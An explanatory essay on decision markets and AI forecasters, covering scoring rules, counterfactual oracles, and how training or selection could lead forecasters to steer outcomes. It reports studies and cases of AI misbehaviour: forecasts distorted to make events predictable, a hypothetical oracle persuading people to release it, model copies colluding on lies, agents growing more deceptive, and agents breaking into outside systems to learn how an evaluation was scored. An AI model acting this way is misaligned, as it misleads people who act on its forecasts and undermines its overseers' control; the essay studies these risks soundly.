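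The guarantee is weaker for actions that the decision-maker doesn't take. A forecaster has no reason to lie about them, but no strong reason to be careful either. In one variant, the decision-maker always takes an action on which the forecasts disagree, if there is one. In theory this makes honesty strictly best for every action, but in practice tiny errors would produce disagreements everywhere and the choice would be close to random. In a more practical variant, the decision-maker chooses at random only among actions he finds acceptable. Forecasters then have to be honest about all of those, and he never has to take a disastrous action, which the rule that Chen and her co-authors propose could require.

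The list of actions must be detailed enough to leave little room for influence. Hudson gives the example of a professor choosing a restaurant. If the forecasts don't specify what he would order, a forecaster can influence his choice of meal by predicting that he will dislike the place, which may lead him to order something cheap. Listing every dish could produce a huge number of options, but he can split them in half, ask about each half, discard the worse one, and repeat until one option is left. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons.

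### A test with trained forecasters

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks trained to forecast. The test had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences favored the actions whose forecasts looked best.

Hudson deliberately let training reward steering. Updates to a model's forecasts were based on how the forecasts affected the decision-maker's choice as well as on their accuracy. Hudson trained some models this way with no safeguard and others on the zero-sum score. The models in the second group were scored against either an identical frozen copy of themselves or a slightly different forecast from the same network, produced by randomly switching off parts of it.

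The models without a safeguard became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because they steered him toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and his results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and his results kept improving. Steering also reinforced itself, because once a model's forecast for an action was poor, training pushed the model to keep him away from that action instead of correcting the forecast.

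In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried to train it out of them. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for influencing the choice, because the incentive to steer depends on the difference between a model's score and its rival's, which is always zero when they make the same forecasts. Competing against a slightly different forecast removed steering faster and more thoroughly, and left the decision-maker better off. Hudson suspects that this version led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. Changing the scoring rule, the number of forecasters or the way he combined their reports made no major difference.

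The experiments show that the incentive works on models that can easily be trained to steer outcomes. They are less informative about rivals with different knowledge, because each model competed only against itself.

### When rivals know different things

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true chances. Suppose instead that Carla knows action 2 has a 45% chance of success, while Dan honestly reports a 10% chance. Both know that action 1 has a 50% chance. If Carla is honest, the decision-maker takes action 1, and she earns nothing because she and Dan agree about that action. If she reports 51% for action 2, the decision-maker takes action 2, and she expects to win $39.88 from Dan.

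The last trader in an ordinary decision market made the same profit with the same lie. The market maker already subtracts the score of the rival forecast she replaced, but she can still choose the action on which that forecast is most mistaken. Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for making outcomes predictable, but a forecaster can still profit from a rival's ignorance.

Averaging the two reports doesn't solve the problem. Carla can report 0% for action 1 and 45% for action 2, which makes the averages 25% and 27.5%. The decision-maker then takes action 2, and Carla expects to win $40.60.

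Hudson considers loosening this assumption the main theoretical work left to do, and thinks the assumption matters less when both forecasts come from the same model. That seems right, but the assumption limits the method's use in markets, which exist largely because people know different things. The method may be better suited to a company that runs several forecasters and can give them all the same evidence.

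The payment rule is also vulnerable to collusion. If Carla and Dan agree to report 20% for action 1 and 25% for action 2, the decision-maker takes action 2 and they both earn zero, the same as if they had been honest. The scores give them no reason to make this agreement, and Dan could win $22.31 by breaking it. But colluding costs them nothing compared with honesty, so a small bribe from someone who wants action 2 might be enough to persuade them. Copies of one AI model might be able to tell the same lie without communicating.

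### Paying for a small error instead of a good score

Forecasting each action separately is supposed to keep the forecast from changing its own target. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the published forecast affects the outcome entirely through the things it is conditional on. In their Covid example, separate forecasts with and without social distancing were enough. But if an alarming forecast also frightened people into staying at home without an order, the forecasts would have to be conditional on that behavior too.

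They then prove that even when this condition holds, no ordinary scoring rule works for every way of turning forecasts into decisions. Suppose the true chances are again 50% for action 1 and 25% for action 2. An official takes action 2 if the forecast for action 1 is at most 40% and the forecast for action 2 is at least 40%, and otherwise takes action 1. If the forecaster is honest, the official takes action 1 and she expects a Brier score of −0.25. If she reports 40% for both, the official takes action 2 and she expects −0.21. Unlike the expert in Othman and Sandholm's example, who lied only about the action the decision-maker rejected, she also misstates the chance for the action the official takes, by 15 points.

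Random choice alone doesn't fix this. If the official ignores the forecasts a third of the time and chooses between the actions with equal probability, an honest forecaster earns about −0.24 and a lying one about −0.22. The honest forecaster earns more only if the official also divides each score by the probability of choosing the action he took. The honest forecaster then earns −0.44 and the lying one −0.47.

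Another solution is to pay for the forecast's error alone. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster with influence accepts some error to make the event more predictable. If the sponsor could charge her only for the error, she would have no reason to do so. He can't observe the true chance, but he can estimate the squared error if the same forecast applies to several independent cases. For n cases, where the event happens in a fraction m of them and the forecast is r, the estimate is

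(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance, since even a perfect forecast rarely matches the observed fraction exactly. The estimate equals the true squared error on average, even with only two cases.

For example, under the Brier rule, the lone forecaster with f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r reports 100%, which makes the true chance 80%. A forecast of 60% would have been correct. Suppose the sponsor charges her the estimated error over two cases.

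| Cases in which the event happens | Charge for reporting 60% | Probability | Charge for reporting 100% | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.16 | 36% | 0 | 64% |
| One | −0.24 | 48% | 0 | 32% |
| Neither | 0.36 | 16% | 1 | 4% |
| Average charge | 0 | | 0.04 | |

On average, the correct forecast now costs her nothing and the exaggerated one costs her 0.04. When the charge is negative, she is paid, so an honest forecaster can gain or lose a good deal by luck.

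This method requires only that some correct forecast exists, not separate forecasts for each action. It also works for questions with many possible outcomes, where Oesterheld and colleagues showed that no ordinary scoring rule can be perfect. But it needs repeated cases, so a sponsor could use it for daily traffic forecasts or similar loan applicants, but not for one election.

It also gives her no reason to prefer one correct forecast over another. In the earlier bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct, and each has an average charge of zero. Similarly, an expert isn't charged for hiding the best action if she forecasts a worse one accurately. The payment no longer gives her a reason to steer the decision, but it doesn't stop her if she has another reason. If every action has some chance of being chosen and the sponsor observes each at least twice, he can charge her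 for errors about all of them.

Conditional forecasts also make retraining simpler. Boeken and colleagues prove that a model with enough data becomes correct after one round of training if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and every action has some chance of being taken. One round is enough because the results of each action don't depend on what the previous model predicted. When the loss is the forecast's error, the resulting forecast is both performatively stable and optimal, two standards that often conflict when the loss is an ordinary score.

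The table compares the repairs.

| Repair | What it needs | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, with payments divided by the probability | A real draw with known probabilities, none of them zero | Forecasts for every action, and their use as causal estimates | Rare, very large payments, and bad actions that the decision-maker must sometimes take |
| The same rule with contracts paid for in advance | The same draw | The same forecasts, and traders from losing more than they paid | The organizer's loss, which has no fixed limit |
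| Surrogate scoring | Many forecasts and a good estimate of the proxy's errors | Forecasts that nobody can check | Mistakes that most forecasters share |
| A share of the result | A goal that can determine a payment | The choice of action | Accuracy, unless the adviser gets a bonus for it, and dividing credit among several advisers |
| Zero-sum scoring | At least two forecasters with the same information | The choice, and the forecast for the action taken | Unequal knowledge, agreed lies and forecasts for other actions |
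| Charging for the estimated error | Several independent cases under the same forecast | Forecasts for the actions taken | One-off events, and the choice among correct forecasts |

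## How a trained forecaster could come to steer outcomes

A payment rule influences human traders because they can work out how to profit from it. An AI forecaster's behavior comes from training, so a bad incentive matters only if training made the forecaster respond to it. Developers usually train forecasters on past questions, where a forecaster can't improve its score by changing the outcome.

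### Why past questions don't reward steering

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date and asked for a probability. They based the reward on the Brier score. Every question had already resolved, so an exaggerated forecast couldn't make the event more likely and could only lower the model's average reward.

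Newer systems also do their own research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches the web, reads pages and looks up financial data before it answers. During training, its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt, so the reward changed what the model did as well as what it forecast. But filters restricted it to information from before each question's cutoff date, and its research couldn't affect the outcomes because the events were already over.

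Overconfident forecasts alone don't prove that a model is steering outcomes. One of the training methods that Turtel and colleagues tried made a model overconfident on questions it had no way to influence. The model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. That share fell to 7.9% when the researchers stopped dividing the rewards for each question by how much those rewards varied.

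Hudson lists four ways a model could still come to use its influence. It might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might select models by their results. A model trained on past questions might behave differently on live ones. Or developers might use something other than gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters in small steps that reduce its error.

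### Searching for the best score

The concern about search appears in early work on "oracles", AI systems that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately assumes the worst case, an extremely intelligent oracle that picks whichever answer gets it the most reward. If escaping human control would bring the most reward, and some answer would persuade people to release it, the oracle gives that answer. Restricting it to answering questions doesn't solve this, because it can influence people through its answers.

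A forecaster can do something similar without being very intelligent. Suppose again that publishing a forecast r makes the event's probability f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r. A program that estimates the chance once, at 60%, and then looks for the report with the lowest expected Brier loss will report 60%. A program that re-estimates the chance for each report it considers will report 100%. Both programs minimize expected Brier loss and differ in only one step of the calculation.

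To steer outcomes in this way, a trading system would have to compare possible trades by their expected profit, predict how the resulting prices would affect the event, and trade in a market that people act on. Predicting how an order will move the price is a normal part of trading, but predicting how depositors will respond to that price is much harder. Developers who wrote the search over possible trades into the program can check whether it includes people's reactions. They may not be able to check this if a neural network learned the search during training.

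Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a forecasting system that seems to be built only for accuracy. A blog post, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, picks out several of the story's worries. Stocks may rise because the system predicts they will, and a miserable but stable world would be easy to predict. A trader in a prediction market could profit from causing any surprise, such as by flooding the streets with jelly beans. The story also imagines part of the system learning to think strategically. Training keeps that part because its forecasts are usually useful, even though it sometimes distorts them for its own purposes.

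The blog post's real examples mostly involve people reacting to forecasts. In 2014, one projection gave as many as 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened, and it helped prompt the international response that prevented them. This shows that forecasts can have large effects, but not that a forecaster learned to cause them. The post asks readers for more examples of prediction systems that make the world more predictable.

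### Selecting models by their results

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether the choice of training method could bring out this behavior. They pointed out that an incentive can exist without a model learning to follow it. To find out when models do learn to follow it, they built tests so simple that any model able to learn to steer almost certainly would.

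In one test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and the model's loss is its squared error. Predicting zero for both is best for the current round. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be zero in the next round, so the model can accept an extra loss of about 0.25 now to make the next round easier. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this, because the training only reduced the error in the current round.

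The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups of models, this often produced models that predicted above 0.5. A model that happened to do so had an easier task afterward, so its results looked better and the procedure copied it. The problem was worse when the groups were larger or the replacements more frequent.

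The other test is a game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Always cooperating therefore averages half a point more per round than never cooperating. The researchers set the models to count only the current round's reward, so the models should never have cooperated. Models trained in the ordinary way passed, but population-based training often produced cooperation. This happened even when the procedure compared models after every round and so couldn't reward planning ahead. The comparison could still favor cooperation, because a model that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, which raises its current reward.

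Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the models rotate through separate copies of the environment, so a model that makes the next round easier helps whichever model arrives next. Context swapping reduced steering to near the ordinary level in most versions of both tests, although groups of ten models compared after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

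It did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where a small neural network predicted which articles users would click on and displayed them prominently. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The audience usually ended up consisting of a single type of user. The simulation included these reactions by design, so the finding is that selection strengthened them, and only among models that were more than 60% accurate.

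A forecasting company could create the same pressure by keeping the models with the best live records. Suppose two models publish forecasts on separate sets of 100 questions, with f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r on each. One always reports 60%, which is correct, and the other always reports 100%. Their expected losses are 0.24 and 0.20, so the exaggerating model will have the better record about five times out of six. If both models instead forecast the same events and the public sees the average, they both benefit when the events become more predictable. The honest model's expected loss is 0.22, and the exaggerating model's is 0.30.

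A market-trading system could come to steer outcomes through selection if developers or customers chose among traders by live profit or accuracy, the traders differed in how they affected events, and each trader's influence mainly improved its own results. The last condition might hold for a forecaster whose predictions a particular company follows, but it would not hold for a small trader betting on a national election.

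### From past questions to live ones

A model trained only on historical data may still use its forecasts to influence outcomes once people start reading them. As Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the model's own forecasts never affected that data, so training neither rewarded nor penalized it for taking such effects into account.

A model that considers how its own forecast will affect the outcome would give the same forecasts on past questions as a model that ignores this effect, so testing on those questions can't distinguish the two. A model might even learn to consider the effect from its training text, which includes people reasoning about how forecasts will change events.

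Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained on old share prices and news. Investors ask it for the price of a stock a year from now and trade on the answer. If it predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls. The investors might all prefer the price to rise, but each is better off selling. People therefore can't be relied on to reject a harmful prediction just because they dislike it.

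A trading system would start steering in this way only if it recognized that it was trading live and that people acted on the price. It would also need to have learned to look for the best score, and to make trades large enough to matter. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible that models will try to maximize their accuracy, and dangerous if they do, but they don't assume that models generally will.

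### Training on live outcomes

Methods other than gradient descent include trying random changes to a trading program and keeping those that make money. Another is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. Krueger and colleagues' game gives some reason for concern about this method. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time, although there was no selection among models. It had credited its current action with rewards that came from its previous one. A trading system that learned from its own live trades and kept repeating similar ones could make the same mistake, crediting today's optimistic trade with a gain that yesterday's helped to cause.

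Developers can also create a reward for steering with ordinary reinforcement learning if they train on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that collects 500 questions each evening, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. A model searches the web and gives a probability, and the system rewards it by the Brier score once the outcome is known, usually the next day. Three small language models generally became more accurate over eight days of this training.

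These models had little chance to steer outcomes, because the system stored their forecasts until the outcomes arrived and nobody could act on them before then. The training method would also cancel much of the benefit of steering, because the model makes four separate attempts at each question and the method rewards those that score better than the others.

Suppose the public did see the average of the four forecasts, with f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, and that three attempts gave 60% and one gave 100%. The average would be 70% and the true chance 65%. The expected loss would be 0.23 for each forecast of 60% and 0.35 for the forecast of 100%, so training would discourage the exaggeration even though it had made the event more predictable. All four attempts share the same outcome, so the exaggeration's effect on the event cancels out when training compares their losses, much as it does under Hudson's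 zero-sum scoring.

That protection disappears if developers publish one forecast per question and compare its reward with an estimate of the usual reward. A forecast of 100% would then earn a higher reward on average than one of 60%, and training would reinforce it. Turtel and colleagues' most accurate model learned from a comparison of this kind, which was harmless there because the questions were old.

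None of these training papers tests whether a model detects or uses its influence on outcomes. They report accuracy, calibration and, in one case, simulated profit. Turtel and colleagues calculated that one-share bets on their 1,265 test questions would have earned $52, but they didn't train the model on profit. Training a model on the profits from its own live trades would strengthen the incentive to steer outcomes, because the model could bet on an unlikely event and then help to cause it.

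Waiting for outcomes is slow, so some developers train models on market prices instead. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that prices may reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. If the model also trades in that market, it could raise its reward by moving the price toward its own forecast.

Another option is to leave outcomes out of the reward. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used another AI model to grade a forecaster's searches, evidence and reasoning while the questions were still open. One of the trained models had a Brier loss of 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.205 for GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for the human benchmark. This training gives no direct reward for making a forecast come true, but it does reward whatever reasoning the grader rates highly.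 Choosing models by their accuracy on live questions could also bring back the incentive to steer.

### Whether a forecaster needs a goal

Sceptics can argue that this treats a forecaster too much like a person. A model that turns evidence into probabilities need not want anything, even a good score. Results for ordinary training support this view. Gradient descent passed Krueger and colleagues' tests, and a model repeatedly retrained on recorded outcomes tends toward a correct forecast rather than the one that scores best. Hubinger and colleagues also think that prediction is the easiest objective to give a model without it acquiring some other goal, because prediction is so simple.

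But a forecaster can steer outcomes without having a goal. In Krueger and colleagues' number-guessing test, each model consisted only of two adjustable numbers, which were its predictions. Such a model can't have a goal, yet selection still favored models that made their own task easier. The sceptics' argument is therefore convincing for a forecaster that developers train once on past questions and then leave alone, unless it has learned to search for the best score. The argument is weaker when developers keep updating or replacing forecasters based on live results.

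### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

The main proposal for removing the reward for steering is Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer by a proper scoring rule. In all other cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its operators shut it down before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

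R = I × S(F, o),

where o is its answer, F is the outcome, S is the score, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. A hidden answer can't influence the outcome through its readers, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it. The random draw gives people a reason to trust the answers they do see, since the oracle doesn't know which ones will count.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, a company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its published forecasts were wrong. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the network predicted 6, and the company then made 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5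 would have been correct.

The oracle therefore answers a different question from the one most readers of a market price are asking. Its answers can be useful as warnings, because people who ask about a danger often want to know what will happen if they do nothing. They are less useful to an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn.

The number of wasted forecasts depends on how many the operator hides. The table uses Han and colleagues' 500 questions a day as an example.

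| Share hidden | Usable forecasts per day | Scored forecasts per day | Days to collect 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | 5 | 200 |
| 10% | 450 | 50 | 20 |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 4 |

The real wait would be longer than the last column shows, because Han and colleagues couldn't retrieve about 36% of outcomes on schedule. That failure rate would add more than half to each figure. The operator also can't hide forecasts only on unimportant questions, because then the oracle would have no incentive to answer the important ones well. A health agency, for example, would sometimes have to respond to an epidemic without seeing the forecast.

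*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) suggests a version that avoids this waste by hiding the answer only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. The oracle works out what would happen if nobody read its answer, and people then read it. Its designers have to build this assumption into the planning model, and a neural network that learned only from scores might not have a separate one.

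The method fails if the forecaster can affect whether people read its forecast. Suppose the operator hides 10% of forecasts and scores only those that stay hidden, but staff open half of the hidden ones that are above 50%. The reward for a scored forecast is one minus its squared error. If the chance of the event is 60%, an honest forecast has a 5% chance of being scored, so its average reward is 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.038. A forecast of 49% has a 10% chance of being scored and an average reward of about 0.075, so the forecaster gains by understating the risk. If the reward were instead the negative Brier score, which is never above zero, the forecaster would gain by getting staff to open the forecast. For an event with a 40% chance, it would do better to report 51%.

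Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against using another forecaster to replace a hidden answer, because the original oracle could predict that people would read the replacement and what effects it would have. Selection will also reward steering again if developers choose among models by how well their published forecasts did. And since hidden forecasts never influence anything, training on them, like training on past questions, leaves it uncertain how a model will behave when people read its answers.

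These conditions are hard to meet in a market. A public exchange can't hide its prices from the people trading on it. A company with a closed market of AI forecasters could hide the closing price from its managers, but it would also have to stop them from consulting other forecasters who might guess that price. Hubinger and colleagues think that ignoring one model's output is not enough if other AI systems are predicting it. They are more hopeful about having a model predict what would happen in a world with no powerful AI systems, but those predictions would reveal little about events that depend on what AI traders do.

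## What changes when the traders are AI systems

A forecaster that has learned to steer outcomes can do little harm if nobody acts on its forecasts. Until recently, people had little reason to act on AI forecasts, because good human forecasters were more accurate. Metaculus (2026), a platform that collects and scores forecasts, said in February that professional human forecasters were still ahead, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

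### How well AI systems forecast

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

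The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and results over four months are weak evidence about forecasts for years ahead. The cup awards points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which probably favors a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares AI wins like these to exhibition results. It also reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark.

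Decision markets need conditional forecasts, and AI systems may be worse at those. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best humans on such questions.

### How much trading AI systems do

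Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes research by the economist Joshua Della Vedova, who found that more accurate traders were not more profitable. They usually traded after the price already reflected what they knew. The profits went to traders who got better prices, for example by trading early or by posting offers and waiting for someone to accept them.

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested this kind of skill by replaying four Kalshi events, with $1,000 to trade on each. It compared a small, older language model with random trading and with a simple rule that buys when a price falls unusually far below its recent average.

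| Trader | Contracts traded | Total profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −2.77% |
| Random trading | 83 | −$5.13 | −0.13% |
| Simple rule | 714 | +$66.68 | +1.67% |

The model lost about 5 cents per contract, only slightly better than the loss of about 6 cents from random trading, and it traded 25 times as much. Four events are too few to rank the traders reliably, and the simple rule made nearly all its profit on one of them. A replay also can't show whether an AI system would manipulate a market, because recorded prices don't respond to a new trader.

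Some AI traders have made money. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi had grown by 6% since June, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so we can't infer much from it about what a typical AI trader earns.

There is no sound public estimate of AI systems' share of trading on Kalshi or Polymarket. The closest figure is for bots, which are accounts that trade automatically, often by fixed rules without AI. Money.bg's *Пазарите за прогнози привличат все повече инвеститори* (a Bulgarian report on the spread of prediction markets) cites Della Vedova's estimate that bots account for more than 80% of the volume in markets with less than $10,000 of trading. About 70% of closed Polymarket markets never passed $10,000.

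But small markets hold little of the money. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the largest 1% of events account for 64% of trading volume, so the bots' share of all trading can't be inferred from their share of small markets. Volume figures are also unreliable. Beyoud (2025) reports that a Columbia University study, not yet peer-reviewed, estimated that 25% of trading on Polymarket over three years was wash trading, in which users inflate volume by rapidly buying and selling the same contracts.

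Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that 11% of nearly 12,000 sampled accounts made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, or about 24 a day. Many of these accounts are probably automated, but the sample overrepresents busy accounts because it was drawn from recent trades on popular events. Kalshi doesn't release comparable data. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky predicts in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasting systems will soon dominate these exchanges, though his company sells such systems.

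### A market with three AI traders

Galanis ran what he believes is the first experiment on whether AI agents can pool private information by trading. Three agents bet on whether a company's profit would exceed a million. The answer depended on three yes/no facts, such as whether sales in one country had passed a million, and each fact was equally likely to be true or false. Each agent knew some of the facts, but together they knew enough to be certain of the answer. They took turns trading with a logarithmic market maker, each starting with £1,000.

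In the easiest version, the answer was "yes" if at least two facts were true. All three were true, and each agent knew one of them. The first agent should therefore have moved the price to 75%. The second could infer from that price that the first agent's fact was true, combine that with its own fact, and move the price to 100%.

In the hardest version, the answer was "yes" only if exactly two facts were true. All three were true again, so the right answer was "no". Agent 1 knew every fact except fact 1, agent 2 every fact except fact 2, and agent 3 every fact except fact 3. Perfect reasoning would have gone like this:

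1. Agent 1 knows that facts 2 and 3 are true. The answer depends on fact 1, so it sets the price at 50%. It would have set the price at zero if facts 2 and 3 were both false, so everyone learns that at least one of them is true.
2. Agent 2 knows facts 1 and 3. If fact 3 were false, fact 2 would have to be true, and agent 2 would know the answer. It leaves the price at 50%, so everyone learns that fact 3 is true.
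3. Agent 3 already knows that facts 1 and 2 are true. It now knows that all three are, and moves the price to zero.

The last agent has to learn from a price that didn't move. This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle. All the models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seems to have recognized it in the market.

Galanis varied the opening price, the number of rounds, whether the agents could post public comments, and whether he instructed them to plan ahead. He ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with twelve teams drawn from eight models, and then 1,728 more in which he told the agents what the earlier markets had shown. In April he added 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

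In the median market of the first group, the right answer closed at a price of nearly 100% in the two easier versions, 73% in the third and an uninformative 50% in the hardest. The table shows how often the price closed within ten points of the truth for the April teams and for the four most capable January teams.

| Version | Four most capable teams, January | Newer models, April |
|---|---|---|
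| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models pooled information better except in the hardest version, where they were only less often badly wrong. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of the hardest markets closed within ten points of the wrong answer. In April that fell to 10.4%, but 66% closed near 50%. Human subjects fail at about the same point, since most people manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

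Public comments, longer trading and instructions to plan ahead did not detectably change accuracy. A misleading opening price did no lasting harm on average, which is mildly reassuring about price manipulation. But the market maker set that price, and agents might be more likely to believe a false price set by another trader.

The agents withheld information from each other. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40. They became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market might end, even when they knew it would last nine rounds. The first two agents didn't become more open at their own last turns, when honesty could not have hurt them. Galanis concludes that they weren't planning ahead. These models therefore seem unlikely to keep up a long bluff, though better planners might. Telling agents about earlier results didn't improve their prices, but it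 made their comments more deceptive.

The agents lost an average of £46 each. Only those trading third made money on average, and more capable agents profited at the expense of less capable ones. The experiment measures only how well AI traders pool information. No agent could influence the outcome, because the facts were fixed before trading began and nobody acted on the price.

### More readers, more influence

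A strong record gives people a reason to follow a forecast, and AI forecasts are also much cheaper than human ones. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human experts can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Hedge funds already buy AI forecasts, and the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Better AI forecasts will plausibly have more influence, but this is an inference, because none of these sources measures how strongly customers react to the forecasts.

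As a forecaster gains influence over the outcome, its incentive to exaggerate can grow faster than expected. Suppose a lone forecaster is paid by the Brier rule, the correct forecast is 60%, and the true chance shifts in proportion to how far the forecast departs from 60%.

| Change in the true chance per 10 points of forecast | Most profitable forecast | True chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 61.3% | 60.1% | 1.1 points |
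| 2 points | 63.3% | 60.7% | 2.7 points |
| 3 points | 67.5% | 62.3% | 5.3 points |
| 4 points | 80% | 68% | 12 points |

Doubling the influence from two points to four more than quadruples the error. The track record that led readers to trust the forecasts might not show this, because most tournament questions are about outcomes that forecasts barely affect, such as the price of Brent crude.

### Acting on the outcome becomes cheaper

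Manipulating an outcome pays when the expected gain on a trader's contracts exceeds the cost of influencing the outcome. AI systems can lower that cost for outcomes that depend on writing, persuading or buying. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

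Suppose a persuasion campaign can raise the chance of a local vote passing by four percentage points. If the campaign costs $10,000, it is profitable only for a trader holding more than 250,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the vote passes. If AI agents can do the same work for $500, the threshold falls to 12,500 contracts. A position limit of 100,000 contracts would prevent the first scheme but not the second.

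The study measured persuasion, not bets or votes. A campaign still has to reach people who are willing to listen, and opponents can use the same tools. AI also doesn't make it any easier to fake an injury in a basketball game. AI helps manipulators most with events that many people decide by talking, reading and clicking.

AI agents are also gaining the ability to both trade and spend money, so an agent could bet on an outcome and pay for something that brings it about. Galanis notes that Robinhood, a large US trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to automate both trading and credit card purchases.

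There is some evidence that agents may take such steps without being asked. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The evaluation was not a market, but the agents did act on outside systems in pursuit of a score.

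### Many accounts, one model

Competition protects a price only if traders decide independently. Trading is already concentrated. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* finds that 1% of accounts make up 79.2% of participation by value. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds that, among accounts that post offers for others to accept, the top 1% handle 84.1% of that side of the trading. These figures count accounts, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several accounts and several people may share one.

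Another possibility with AI traders is that unrelated people use the same model. Nobody has measured how common this is on either exchange. It will probably spread, because most AI forecasters rely on language models from a handful of companies.

Traders who share a model will tend to share its mistakes. Suppose 100 equally weighted forecasts each have a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel and the average has a typical error of 1 point. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

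10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/100).

If a hundred forecasters each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has a typical error of about 9 points, which is hardly better than one forecaster's. The formula in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* implies that if accounts with 60% of the capital overestimate an event's probability by 10 points and everyone else is right, the price will be 6 points too high, even if no one intended to distort it.

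Companies reduce the overlap by giving their systems different data and combining models from several developers. Galanis found weak evidence that variety helps. Teams whose members differed more in capability made smaller errors in the worst fifth of markets but not in the typical market. Only four of his first twelve teams were mixed.

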